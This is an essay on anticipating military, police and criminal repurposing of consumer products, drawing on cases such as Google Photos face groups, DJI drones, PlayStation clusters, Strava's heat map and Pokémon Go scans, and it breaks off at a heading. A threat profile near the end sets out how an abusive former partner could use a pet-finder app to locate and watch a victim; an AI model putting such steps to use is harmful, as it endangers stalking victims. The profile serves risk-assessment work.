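# Anticipating security uses of consumer technology: how developers and evaluators can foresee what states and attackers will do with ordinary features

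## How consumer features become useful to states and attackers

Armies, intelligence services, police forces and criminals regularly find uses for products that companies build for ordinary customers. An app that sorts holiday pictures can help find a wanted person, and a program that copies voices for audiobooks can help a fraudster sound like somebody's son. Anticipating such uses falls mostly to developers and to evaluators, the people who test what a system can do. Before a feature is released or soon after, they have to work out who outside the intended market would want it, what for, and how good it would have to be to be worth using.

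Google Photos, a free picture-storage service, lets customers search their photos by face through a feature called Face Groups. According to Google's *Face Groups retention policy*, the software detects whether a photo has a face in it. If the customer has the feature on, it turns each face into a "face model", a set of numbers, and uses the numbers to estimate whether two images show the same person. It then groups photos with very similar faces, and the customer can name the group. A parent can type a daughter's name and find ten years of her birthday photos. If parents label their own faces, the feature can also use the photos' locations to show where they were at different times, according to Google's *Label your face group*.

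An intelligence officer can use the same steps. The officer uploads pictures of people whose names the agency already knows, adds pictures of a crowd, and looks at who turns up in both. In The Intercept's *Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024), a Google spokesperson says that the product "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". That is accurate but makes little difference here, since the officer supplies the names, just as the parent does. Google tells customers that face groups "aren't perfect" and invites feedback, which is a reasonable way to handle a cousin in the wrong album. Mistakes are more serious when the officer is looking for wanted people, because a wrong match can get someone jailed.

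Four terms help distinguish ordinary uses of a feature from security uses. A *capability* is something a system can do, such as matching two photos of the same face, regardless of the product it is in. A *consumer feature* is a capability packaged for ordinary customers. A *security-relevant use* is use by a state for war, intelligence or policing, or by an attacker for intrusion, fraud or coercion. The term is neutral and also covers police use of a feature to find a missing child. *Repurposing* means using a product, its underlying technology or its data for a purpose its maker did not build it for.

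The last basic term is *marginal usefulness*, which means how much better, cheaper or faster an actor can do something with the feature than with the best alternative it already has. Researchers who study misuse use the term "marginal risk". Marginal usefulness depends on the actor as much as on the feature. US Army special forces hold a contract for Clearview AI, a commercial face search tool, and Biometric Update reports that the Army's justification links the software to identifying "high-value targets". A photo app probably adds little for a unit that has Clearview, but it could add a great deal for someone who is trying to trace a former partner and has no other tool.

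### Three routes from customer to security user

The simplest route is for a state or attacker to use the product as sold, with no need to sign a contract or talk to a salesperson. Frenkel reported in *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* that Israeli intelligence officers used Google Photos this way in Gaza, and that one officer rated it above the alternatives. The maker sees one more account, and the only barriers are the terms of use and whatever the maker happens to notice about that account.

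An actor or its contractor can also reuse the underlying technology, or a model that learned from customers' data. The photo app Ever, a well-documented example, began in 2013 as a place to store pictures. Solon and Farivar (2019), in *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business*, describe how its managers decided that a free photo app would never be a big enough business and turned to selling face recognition. The US consumer protection regulator, the FTC, alleged that between September 2017 and August 2019 the company combined millions of faces from customers' photos with faces from public datasets. The company used technology from one of these combined datasets in both the app's face-grouping feature and its service for business clients. It told prospective military clients that the technology could "enhance surveillance capabilities".

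Paravision began as a family photo app company that sold software trained on its customers' photos, but not the photos themselves. When Solon and Farivar wrote about it in May 2019, its only clients were private companies. It later closed the app, changed its name to Paravision, and promised to delete the photos and not train on them. Because the software had learned from the photos, a settlement in early 2021 required the company to delete its models and algorithms as well as the photos. In March 2022, Paravision (2022) announced an agreement with the US Defense Department to help prepare data for AI. These sources give good evidence that a family photo app company became a defence supplier, but no evidence that the military benefited from the family photos themselves. Pokémon Go players' scans of public places also went into a company's mapping models.

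The remaining route is through information that the product exposes about its users. A fitness company's public map of its customers' runs, for example, showed the outlines of military bases. A state or attacker needs only the exposed information, not the feature or the model. Similarly, the location history that Google offers to people who label their own faces is pleasant for them to have, but it is also useful to anyone who gets into their account or seizes their phone.

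A single product can be open to all three, and different people in a company are in a position to notice each one. Staff who watch for abuse may spot an unusual account, but they will not hear about a licensing deal, and neither they nor the sales team will check what outsiders can learn from a public map.

### Dual use, and why consumer products strain it

Governments call technology with both civilian and military purposes "dual use", an idea that comes from export control. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such goods that 42 countries recognise. Officials list the controlled items, and exporters need a licence to ship them. This suits machine tools and chemicals, which are physical goods that an identifiable seller ships to an identifiable buyer.

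The term "dual-use" suits software less well. Both Wassenaar and the European Union's export rules cover some software but exempt whatever is "generally available to the public". A free photo app would seem to be exempt, even though its general availability is what lets any army use it. AI policy has not settled the matter either. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI referred to "dual-use" models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the EU's AI Act does not apply the term to AI models. The term's scope also varies. Export controllers use it to refer to weapons and armies, which leaves out fraudsters and, mostly, the police.

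Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, uses two concepts that apply to consumer features. *Distinguishability* is how easily other states can tell civilian from military uses of a technology. *Convertibility costs* are the further research, testing in military conditions, and fitting to existing equipment needed to turn a civilian capability into a military one. Hickey argues that foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, are low on both because they are so general. A model that answers customers' questions can be used for intelligence analysis without much rebuilding. When an actor uses a consumer product as sold, almost no conversion is needed.

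The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) notes that experts disagree about how easily armies can adapt civilian technology, and that a civilian tool may fail or give an enemy access under conditions it wasn't designed for. More important for forecasting, the article adds that GPS began in the military and later reached consumers, whereas most of the interesting advances in AI now start in commercial firms, whose developers know their products might have military uses but don't design with those uses in mind. Some technology still moves from government suppliers toward consumer products. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that Meta licensed software for a test version of its smart-glasses app from Rank One, a company that earns about 80 percent of its revenue from government clients.

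Four ordinary facts about consumer products make all this harder to manage.

- They are cheap, often free, so an actor can try one without a budget line.
- They sell widely. The companion app for Meta's glasses is on more than 50 million phones, which leaves no moment at which a licensing officer could look at the buyer.
- They change all the time. In December 2025 Google put shortcuts to people's faces into the search function of Google Photos and announced it in a help forum post, as Android Authority (2025) reported. Meta went further: WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* found core parts of an unreleased face-recognition system in the app as early as January 2026, switched off, while the company was still describing the idea as something it was "thinking through". A review of last summer's version can miss the feature that matters.
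- Their makers test them for customer satisfaction. A photo company wants to know whether people like their albums. It has little commercial reason to measure how often a stranger's face matches one on a list of suspects, which is the number an intelligence service would ask for first.

### The timing problem

Even a developer who takes all of this seriously may find no right moment to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a designer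 could have changed almost anything about it but could not have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the smog, too many other things depended on the car as it was.

A company can change software overnight, but removing a feature can take longer once a business depends on it. Meta deleted its dormant face-recognition code, which no customer had ever used, one day after WIRED wrote about it. Ever launched its face-grouping feature in February 2017 and built a business on the related models. About four years after the launch, the regulator's settlement required the company to delete them.

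Collingridge thought that forecasting was hopeless and advised making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this advice still requires forecasting. Keeping decisions correctable costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. Croy resolves this by arguing that some consequences are easier to predict than others. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908, because so much about it was already familiar.

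In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews decades of mostly environmental and safety risks and finds that societies cope fairly well with new technology when they already understand how the harm comes about. They cope badly when the harm depends on what people choose to do with a versatile product, such as a smartphone. Photo apps and AI assistants are also highly versatile, but the people who might misuse them usually want to do familiar things. Police looked for faces in crowds long before computers, and con artists have long pretended to be relatives. A forecast is therefore more reliable if it starts from these tasks rather than from the product, though it will still miss uses that nobody had wanted before.

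### How states and criminals differ as users

Different actors have different tasks, and a forecaster who groups them all as "bad actors" loses most of the information needed to predict what they will do. States and criminals differ in budget, patience, legal powers and tolerance of error, and these differences largely determine which features interest them.

States have more money and time than most criminals, so they judge consumer features differently. In May 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security awarded a $25 million contract for iris scanning without competitive bidding, according to Michigan Public (2026). An agency that can spend this way will adopt a consumer feature only if it works better than specialist equipment or is available sooner, whereas a petty fraudster compares the feature with doing the job by hand. States can also wait for technology to be developed. Rank One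 developed long-range face recognition for US Special Operations Command under a research contract, and says its software could identify a face from up to a kilometre away. Few criminals would pay for years of research, because they want something that works this week and needs little setup.

Legal powers matter at least as much, because they determine who has the data. A face-matching tool is of little use without named faces to match against. States have passport files and prison records, and they can make people stand in front of a camera. According to the Lieber Institute, the UN's humanitarian office reported in November 2023 that displaced people in Gaza were "ordered to show their IDs" and go through what looked like a face scan. Criminals have to steal such data, buy it or collect it from public pages. States are therefore likely to prefer features that get better with large files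 of names, faces and places, while criminals are likely to prefer features that need only a few seconds of somebody's voice or a working login.

How much error a state or attacker can tolerate depends on who bears the consequences. States often seem to need less accuracy than criminals do, even though they answer to courts and voters. A soldier at a checkpoint who stops the wrong person loses some minutes, while the person may lose days. A fraudster who makes a thousand calls can fail on nearly all of them and still profit. But an intelligence service running one delicate operation, or a thief with a single chance at a bank account, can tolerate hardly any errors. The same organisation can tolerate many errors in one task and few in another.

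Some actors fall between criminals and states. CNA's *The extremist risk behind smart glasses* (2026), a researcher's commentary, warns that extremists may turn to smart glasses next. Such groups tend to have a criminal's budget but patience closer to a state's, so a forecaster who uses only those two categories will misclassify them.

This suggests that forecasters should start with precedents, since past repurposing is the best available guide to what actors bother with. They can then list possible users and uses and write them up as threat profiles, one for each actor and its chain of tasks. The product's ordinary evaluations are worth reading only after that, because forecasters need a task in mind to know which scores matter and how high they have to be. The developer can then decide what to change, restrict or leave alone. Later, someone has to check the forecast against what people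 actually did with the feature.

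## What past cases of military repurposing show

Camera drones, game consoles, a running app and a Pokémon game all attracted the interest of armies or armed groups. For each, it helps to ask what the company sold, what the military user gained, how the price compared with that of military equipment, who could have foreseen the use, and what the maker did afterwards. The *lead time* is the interval between the first public sign that a use was possible and its first documented occurrence. It is a rough measure because people can disagree about what counts as a sign, and armies rarely announce when they first try something.

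### Camera drones

In January 2013, the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small four-rotor drone, for $679. It came ready to fly, held its position by GPS when the pilot let go of the sticks, and had a mount for a sports camera. Flying it took almost no skill, which appealed to hobbyists and also to fighters who had no air force.

Islamic State, the jihadist group that took over large parts of Iraq and Syria, was using consumer drones by August 2014, about nineteen months after the Phantom went on sale. That month it released a video with aerial footage of a Syrian military base. At first its fighters used drones mostly for observation. In October 2016 a drone that the group had rigged with explosives killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and over the following winter, in the battle for Mosul, its pilots dropped small munitions on Iraqi troops. General Raymond Thomas,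 who then led US Special Operations Command, said in May 2017 that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped on one day when about 70 drones were in the air. Soldiers on the ground were shooting at consumer drones with rifles, even though the coalition had complete control of the sky at the heights where jets fly.

The nearest military equivalent was the Raven, a hand-launched reconnaissance plane that cost the US Army roughly $35,000 apiece without the control equipment, about as much as fifty Phantoms. The Raven flew much farther and could see in the dark, so an American unit that already had one gained little from a Phantom. Islamic State could not buy Ravens. Its best alternative to a Phantom was a home-made aircraft or a man on a roof with binoculars, so it gained a great deal from having one.

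People had warned about the misuse of small drones for years. Eugene Miasnikov, a Russian arms control researcher, published a report in 2004 on how terrorists might use small unmanned aircraft. In September 2013 a protester flew a small drone to within a few metres of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, at a campaign rally. DJI responded in early 2017, about two and a half years after the first Islamic State video. It extended its geofence, the software that stops a drone from flying in certain places, over large parts of Iraq and Syria. The restriction worked only on drones running up-to-date DJI software, and sellers soon offered ways around it.

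In Ukraine, consumer drones went from improvised weapons to standard ones. Volunteers had flown them against Russian-backed forces since 2014, and after the full-scale invasion of February 2022 both armies used DJI's Mavic 3, which sold for about $2,000, to find targets and correct artillery fire. DJI suspended business in both countries that April and said it opposed military use of its products. Its drones kept reaching the front because volunteers and traders could buy them almost anywhere else. The Ploughshares Monitor observed in 2023 that the war had put a variety of civilian technologies on the battlefield with seemingly little alteration.

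In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month. By then soldiers were also building attack drones from hobby racing parts for around $500 each, and Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of these in 2025. LUCAS, a much longer-ranged American attack drone that the US military promotes as low-cost, costs $35,000. At this scale "repurposing" is hardly the right word, as Ukraine has drone factories and, since June 2024, a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. But the hobby market supplied the first aircraft and many of the parts, and had already driven prices down.

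### Game consoles

In April 2000, a month after the PlayStation 2 went on sale in Japan and before Sony had sold it abroad, Japan's trade ministry placed the console under export controls for goods with possible military uses. Officials were concerned that its processor could handle images fast enough to help guide a missile. The console sold for 39,800 yen, and anyone taking more than 50,000 yen's worth out of the country needed a permit, so a traveller could take only one without a permit.

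Sony got its permits, launched the PlayStation 2 in the United States in October 2000, and eventually sold more than 150 million. That December, some news outlets reported that Iraq had bought several thousand of the consoles to get around United Nations sanctions. Nobody has produced public evidence for this, and there is no public record of a PlayStation 2 being used in a missile.

So the missile forecast looks like a false alarm. The officials seem to have reasoned from the chip's speed, because missile guidance takes computing. But American cruise missiles had navigated by comparing terrain with stored maps since the 1980s, on far slower computers. A government trying to build such a missile in 2000 could get a decent processor by buying a desktop computer. It had harder problems, such as engines, sensors and accurate maps. It is possible, but not very plausible, that the permits deterred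 a buyer who left no trace, since by Christmas an agent with a credit card could have bought consoles in any large American city.

The officials were right about the more general point that a console offers unusual computing power for its price. In 2003 researchers at the University of Illinois wired about 70 PlayStation 2s together into a scientific computer for roughly $50,000. An air force later did the same with PlayStation 3s on a much larger scale.

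Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 and allowed owners to install Linux, a free operating system, so the console could run ordinary scientific programs. Within a year Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, was simulating black holes on a handful of them. By late 2009 the US Air Force Research Laboratory had 336 and was looking to buy 2,200 more, and in December 2010 it presented the Condor Cluster, a supercomputer containing 1,760 consoles along with graphics processors and ordinary servers. Researchers planned to use it for jobs such as sharpening radar images and sorting satellite pictures. The cluster cost about $2 million, which the laboratory put at a tenth or less of the price of a comparable conventional machine. Part of the saving came from buying the consoles without games, because Sony had priced the hardware low in the expectation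 of earning its money on game sales.

Sony left Linux support out of the slimmer PlayStation 3 it released in 2009. In April 2010 it removed the feature from older consoles through a software update, citing security, after hackers had used Linux to attack the console's copy protection. Neither change was a response to the Air Force. The Air Force laboratory could keep its machines running by never installing the update, but it could not use new consoles as spares.

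Both consoles were cheap and plentiful. The PlayStation 3 also had a supported way to run other software, and it met a real buyer's need for a lot of computing power on a limited budget. The Japanese officials had in mind a capability and a frightening use for it, but no particular actor who lacked that capability.

### Strava's map and later fitness leaks

Strava is an app that records runs and bicycle rides by GPS. In November 2017 the company published a new version of its global heat map, which was free to view and showed where its users had exercised. The map drew on a billion activities and about three trillion location points. On 27 January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student of international security, pointed out on Twitter that anyone could identify American bases on it. Journalists and hobbyists spent the weekend finding more, in Afghanistan, Syria, Niger and elsewhere.

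Strava's heatmap named nobody and left out activities that users had marked as private. This worked well enough in London, where one soldier's run was hard to pick out among thousands of others. But in rural Afghanistan hardly anyone except foreign soldiers used the app, so their laps around the perimeter fence showed up as bright lines on a dark map. Combining people's data hides individuals but still reveals a group that supplies nearly all the data in a place.

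The map offered an opposing army information it would otherwise have to get from satellites or from people watching the gate. Commercial satellite pictures already showed many of these bases, but the map also showed which roads and paths people used, and that a compound was occupied at all. There is no public evidence that anyone used it to plan an attack. Ruser's post came 87 days after the map was published, but others may have noticed the bases earlier without saying so. An intelligence service that spotted them in November would have had good reason to keep quiet.

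Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have raised a concern in those 87 days. The US Army had itself given some soldiers fitness trackers in 2013 to encourage exercise. After Ruser's post, Strava's chief executive promised to work with military officials. In March 2018 the company limited street-level detail to registered users and stopped showing paths that very few people had used. In August the Pentagon barred personnel from using location features on their devices in operational areas.

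These measures dealt with the map, but later leaks mostly came through individual profiles. In July 2018 the investigative group Bellingcat and the Dutch outlet De Correspondent showed that Polar, a Finnish maker of fitness watches, let anyone find people who exercised at military and intelligence sites and trace their runs home. Polar suspended its public map. In 2022 the Israeli group FakeReporter found that an unknown user had uploaded fake runs inside Israeli bases, which made Strava list the real people who ran there. In July 2023 a gunman killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, on his morning run in Krasnodar. Reporters noticed that Rzhitsky had been posting his routes publicly, but it is unknown whether the killer used them. The French newspaper Le Monde tracked several presidents' bodyguards through Strava in 2024, and in January 2025 it did the same with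 crew members of France's nuclear submarines.

Rob Nicholls, a University of Sydney researcher quoted in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (Taylor, 2026), says a number of militaries have issued directives against using devices that combine GPS with sharing. The problem has persisted despite these directives because the feature that exposes soldiers is also why people use these products. People use Strava to show their runs to others, and new recruits arrive with the app already on their phones.

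### Pokémon Go and navigation without GPS

Soldiers revealed their locations by posting their runs, and Pokémon Go players supplied street-level footage that a company used to train machines. The American firm Niantic launched the game in 2016. From 2021, players could earn virtual items by filming a public landmark from several angles, an optional activity that only a small share of players took up, according to PhoneArena's *Niantic Spatial denies rumor about the U.S. military using Pokemon Go data*. Players who agreed gave Niantic a perpetual, transferable licence to copy, modify and distribute the material, according to the terms quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*.

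Niantic wanted the scans for a *visual positioning system*, software that works out where a camera is from its images. *Large Geospatial Model* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) explains the method. The company builds a detailed three-dimensional map of a place from many scans, taken at different times of day. When someone points a phone at the same place, the software compares the new image with the map and calculates the phone's position to within centimetres, along with the direction it is facing. A player can then leave a cartoon creature beside a particular bench for the next player to find.

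A map like this covers only what someone has filmed. If every scan of a church shows the front door, the map cannot locate a person standing behind the church. Niantic's solution, announced on 12 November 2024, was to train one large model on all the places together. A model trained on scans of thousands of churches can produce a reasonable estimate of the back of one that players have filmed only from the front.

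Armies have an obvious use for machines that can find their way by sight, because GPS signals are weak and both sides in Ukraine jam or fake them. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes operating without GPS as an "operational reality" to which American doctrine and procurement have not yet adapted. Two days after Niantic's announcement, Nick Waters, an analyst at Bellingcat and a former British Army officer, said at a public event that such models would be "unbelievably useful" to the military and asked whether Niantic might sell to it. Brian McClendon, then a senior vice president of the company, replied that he "could definitely see" governments and militaries buying the model, as 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data ‘Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue’* reported. He added that a purely military use that amplified war would be a problem.

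In May 2025 Niantic sold its games to Scopely, a Saudi-owned company, and moved its mapping business and the scans into a new firm, Niantic Spatial. On 16 December 2025, thirteen months after Waters asked his question, the new firm announced a partnership with Vantor, a defence contractor until recently called Maxar Intelligence. Vantor's Raptor software locates drones by comparing their video with three-dimensional terrain data, and Niantic Spatial's software does the equivalent at ground level. Vantor (2025) describes a combined system in which a drone and a person on the ground could share coordinates without a satellite signal, with field tests planned for early 2026.

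The announcement gives no price to compare with that of military equipment. Armies also have other ways to navigate without GPS. DroneXL, a news site about drones, reports that the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point went through seven generations of navigation systems in about three years, arriving at one that matches terrain using a cheap night camera. Niantic Spatial, which got much of its early data in exchange for in-game rewards, adds the view from the ground.

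#### Thirty billion of what?

The story became widely known in June 2026, when the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported it. *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (2026), an English summary in NL Times, reports nearly 30 billion scans from hundreds of millions of players. DroneXL and others repeated that figure.

The 30 billion figure almost certainly refers to images, not scans. When it launched, Niantic Spatial (2025) said that its model drew on "over 30 billion posed images", meaning images with a known camera position and direction. A scan is a short video. Brachmann and Prisacariu reported in late 2024 that about a million new scans arrived each week, each with hundreds of images. At that rate, 30 billion scans would take more than 500 years. If a scan yields 300 images, 30 billion images would need only 100 million scans, or about two years' worth. This is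 consistent with *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots* (Gioino, 2026), which describes a model trained on billions of images and hundreds of millions of scans.

Pokémon Go players took only some of the pictures. PhoneArena attributes them to several Niantic games, and Niantic Spatial says in its company profile that they come "from ground and overhead sensors". The number from Pokémon Go alone is not public.

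#### What the two firms deny

Vantor told Trouw that it would not use Pokémon Go data, but declined to say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku, a games news site, that its agreement with Vantor was at a very early stage and that "sharing this data is not part of the agreement". Both firms told Taylor that Vantor had not received the game's scans, and confirmed that the scans had helped to train Niantic Spatial's models.

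The denials and the accusation are compatible. Niantic Spatial can keep every video to itself and still supply a partner with software that is better because of them. The company describes its models as the product of training, "not a copy of or a means of accessing the underlying scans". This is a good answer to a player who fears that a soldier might watch the video he filmed inside his flat, but not to one who objects to having helped at all. Some headlines went much further than the firms did. PhoneArena reported that Niantic Spatial was "not working with the military", although the company lists defence as one of its three main business areas. In May 2026 Niantic Spatial (2026) announced that its positioning system had qualified for a Pentagon marketplace from which defence agencies can buy directly. It followed this with a similar US Army listing on 8 June, two days after the NL Times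 article.

The players' contribution is harder to determine. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at TU Delft, told Trouw that the system would never have advanced so quickly without them, and that they had contributed to military uses indirectly, "perhaps minimally but still effectively". The company told Gioino that no single source defines the model and that more and more of the training data comes from business customers. McClendon, now chief technology officer of Niantic Spatial, told Gioino that the firm treats player data as very high-quality training material that helps its models interpret worse data from elsewhere. That suggests the scans matter more than their share of the training data implies, including in places where nobody played the game.

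There is still no public record of the combined system being used in combat. Vantor won a US Army contract worth up to $217 million in February 2026, but the contract is for terrain data used in training simulations. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* notes that nothing public connects the players' scans to that contract. Niantic Spatial says it works with customers to ensure responsible use. Players can no longer make scans, but the company attributes this to the sale to Scopely, not to concern about military use.

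### The cases side by side

| Product | What the military user gained | Against the alternative | Sign or warning beforehand | Lead time | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI camera drones, from $679 | Aerial view, later cheap attack | Raven: about $35,000 per aircraft | Miasnikov's 2004 report; Merkel rally, 2013 | 19 months from the Phantom's launch; ten years from the 2004 report | Geofence in 2017; left Russia and Ukraine in 2022 |
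| PlayStation 2, 39,800 yen | Nothing documented | Desktop computers did as well | Japan's export controls, 2000 | No documented use | Applied for permits |
| PlayStation 3, about $400 by 2010 | A supercomputer for image processing | A tenth of the usual price or less | Linux support, 2006; university clusters, 2007 | About 3 years | Removed Linux, for other reasons |
| Strava heat map, free | Location of bases and routes | Satellites, human observers | The map itself | 87 days to public discovery | Hid rarely used paths; required registration for detail |
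| Pokémon Go, free | Possible help with navigation without GPS | No public price | Waters's question, November 2024 | 13 months to a partnership; no documented combat use | Denied sharing data; scanning ended with the sale |

The lead times differ mainly because some products took more work than others to get from a sign of possible military use to actual use. Strava's map required no work. Someone had to take the Phantom to a war, and the Air Force had to write software for its consoles and then get a purchase approved. A developer could start estimating how much warning to expect by asking how much work an actor still has to do.

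Certain features do come up again and again:

- A low price, compared with military equipment and with the buyer's budget. The drones and the PlayStation 3 were both cheap enough to lose or break, and a unit could try a few without asking anyone senior.
- Large supply. Ukraine could lose 10,000 drones a month because factories were already making them for hobbyists.
- Easy modification. Linux support made the PlayStation 3 useful to the Air Force, and hobbyists had already worked out how to put racing drones together from parts.
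- An urgent military need that existing equipment does not meet, such as seeing over the next street in Mosul or navigating under jamming in Ukraine.
- Data gathered at scale. This is what Strava and Pokémon Go have in common, and both companies got it from people who were enjoying themselves and thinking about something else.

Of these signs, the urgent need deserves the most weight. Almost every successful gadget is cheap and plentiful, so those two signs alone would flag far too many products. The PlayStation 2 had both, and no military use came of it. A product team is also least likely to notice the need, because it has nothing to do with the product. Nobody at a game company would learn about GPS jamming by studying how people play, whereas Waters, who had been in the army, saw the connection within two days.

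Makers could restrict their own services for everyone at once, as Strava did when it changed its map, but restrictions on objects that customers already owned or could buy in another country mostly caused inconvenience. Sony's removal of Linux and the end of scanning in Pokémon Go also made military use harder, though the reasons for both changes were commercial or technical and unrelated to war.

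### Why these cases cannot give a probability

We can't use these cases to estimate a new feature's risk by counting how many of the signs it has, because every case is famous for having attracted military interest. Companies release thousands of consumer products a year. Armies ignore nearly all of them, and nobody writes about the ones they ignore. Statisticians call this *selection bias*, meaning that the way the examples were collected is connected to what one wants to measure.

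To see what is missing, suppose that a forecaster wants to know how much a sign should raise the estimated chance of repurposing. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the sign are

odds before × (share of repurposed products with the sign ÷ share of other products with the sign).

Case histories can show how common a trait is among repurposed products, but not how common it is among other products. As a hypothetical example, if one product in a thousand is repurposed, and 80 percent of repurposed products are cheap compared with 60 percent of all others, learning that a product is cheap raises its chance of being repurposed only from 0.1 percent to about 0.13 percent. If half of repurposed products meet an urgent military need but only 2 percent of others do, learning that a product meets such a need raises its chance to about 2.4 percent. Military need is therefore far more informative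 in this example, but case histories alone would make cheapness look like the better predictor because more of the repurposed products are cheap.

Secrecy distorts the collection further. Armies have little reason to disclose that they use a consumer product successfully, and even less to disclose that they tried one and gave up, so both kinds of case are missing. Journalists also prefer ironic stories. Pokémon Go got worldwide coverage before anyone had shown a military use in the field, and a repurposed warehouse scanner probably would not have. The PlayStation 2, the one apparent false alarm here, is on record because a government made its worry official, while wrong forecasts that stay inside a company usually disappear.

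A better estimate would require listing products without regard to what became of them, such as every camera or mapping product released in a given year, and then searching for military uses of each. The search would still miss secret uses. The famous cases can show that a particular path from consumer product to military use exists, and what someone had to do at each step. For a developer looking at a new feature, they are most useful as a source of questions about who lacks a capability the feature could provide, and how much work that person would need to do to adapt it to their task.

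## Listing who might use a feature and for what

A developer who wants to list the possible users of a new feature can start from a procedure published by the US government. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives voluntary guidelines for companies that build large AI models. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Objective 1 is to identify possible misuse before developing the model. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on this second draft until 15 March 2025, and NIST still listed it among its current drafts a year later.

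Developers begin by predicting what the planned model will be able to do, using evidence from a *proxy model*, an existing system similar to it. The institute prefers proxies that many people already use and have studied. It also suggests looking at clearly weaker or stronger systems, because if a weaker system already causes trouble, the new one probably will too. For each proxy, developers collect evidence on how often people misuse it, how much it helps with harmful tasks in practice, and whether its safeguards work. They then write down how the planned model differs and how uncertain that makes the forecast. If they can't rule out a worrying capability, they should plan to test more often during development.

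Next they write *threat profiles*, each of which describes an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, the tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. A profile includes the whole chain because a model usually helps with only part of it. For example, someone who gets excellent chemistry advice from a chatbot still has to obtain the chemicals. One capability may need several profiles. The institute gives the example of software that finds security flaws automatically, which a criminal gang and a state would use differently.

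Finally, developers estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, compared with what the actor could do using tools it already has. The institute tells them to consider whether the model makes the activity cheaper, more effective or more frequent, how many people would want to do it, and what other obstacles they face.

Most consumer features fall outside these guidelines, which cover "dual-use foundation models". The definition of that term comes from President Biden's revoked executive order and requires at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A good face-matching network can have fewer than 100 million, and some programs that copy voices have fewer than a billion. The institute acknowledges in a footnote that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, but it leaves them out. A company could therefore follow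 the guidelines for its chatbot without ever writing a threat profile for its photo app.

The procedure doesn't depend on a model's size, though, so a developer can still apply it to a photo app. Accounting for context is harder. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded to the first draft with *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which asked the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. Nearly every consumer feature belongs in the second group. Whether matching two faces is harmful depends on whose faces they are and who is asking, so a threat profile has to include that information.

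### A threat profile for a lost-pet finder

Suppose a company plans an app that finds lost pets. An owner uploads a few photos of a missing dog, and the app looks for the dog in pictures from other customers' phones and doorbell cameras. The owner then gets a map with the time and place of each sighting.

The closest real product is Search Party, which Amazon's doorbell company Ring introduced in 2025 to look for lost dogs in footage from its customers' outdoor cameras. It is a good proxy for the invented app. The important difference is that Search Party lets the camera's owner decide whether to tell the dog's owner about a match, while the invented app sends sightings straight to whoever uploaded the photos.

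Dogs usually live with people, so an app that can locate a dog can often locate a person. The actor in this profile is a man whose partner left him, took their dog and moved to an address she keeps secret. He has years of photos of the dog, little money, no technical skill and a lot of time.

| Task | How he would do it now | What the app changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learn which town she lives in | Ask friends, watch social media | Sightings show the town |
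| Find the street | Hire an investigator or search in person | Repeated sightings cluster near her home |
| Learn when she goes out | Watch the street | Sightings have times, and dogs go out at regular hours |
| Approach her | Travel there | Nothing |

The harm is stalking and possibly assault. The app helps with three of the four tasks, the ones where he would otherwise be most likely to fail or attract attention. Friends can refuse to tell him, an investigator may ask why he wants to know, and neighbours may notice a man sitting in a parked car. The app lets him avoid all these people by making a request that looks like a worried owner's.

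He could still be hindered because few people in her town may have the app, and a common-looking dog such as a black Labrador will produce many false sightings. That second problem wouldn't arise with a distinctive dog, such as a three-legged greyhound. Asking for proof of ownership would not do much to stop him, because he may well be the dog's registered owner.

No one has data on an invented app, but there is good evidence about how abusive partners use technology. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed et al., 2018), a study with 89 participants, found that many of their attacks were technically simple. The abuser often just logged in to the victim's phone or account and used its normal menus, or installed a ready-made app. The developer should therefore expect someone to try this soon after launch if the app becomes popular. The harm would affect one victim at a time but could be very serious.

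The list would need a separate profile for police looking for a suspect who owns a distinctive dog. They might never open the app, because they can send the company a legal demand for its records. They also have phone records and number-plate cameras, so the app would usually help them less than it would help the former partner.

### Describing the actor precisely

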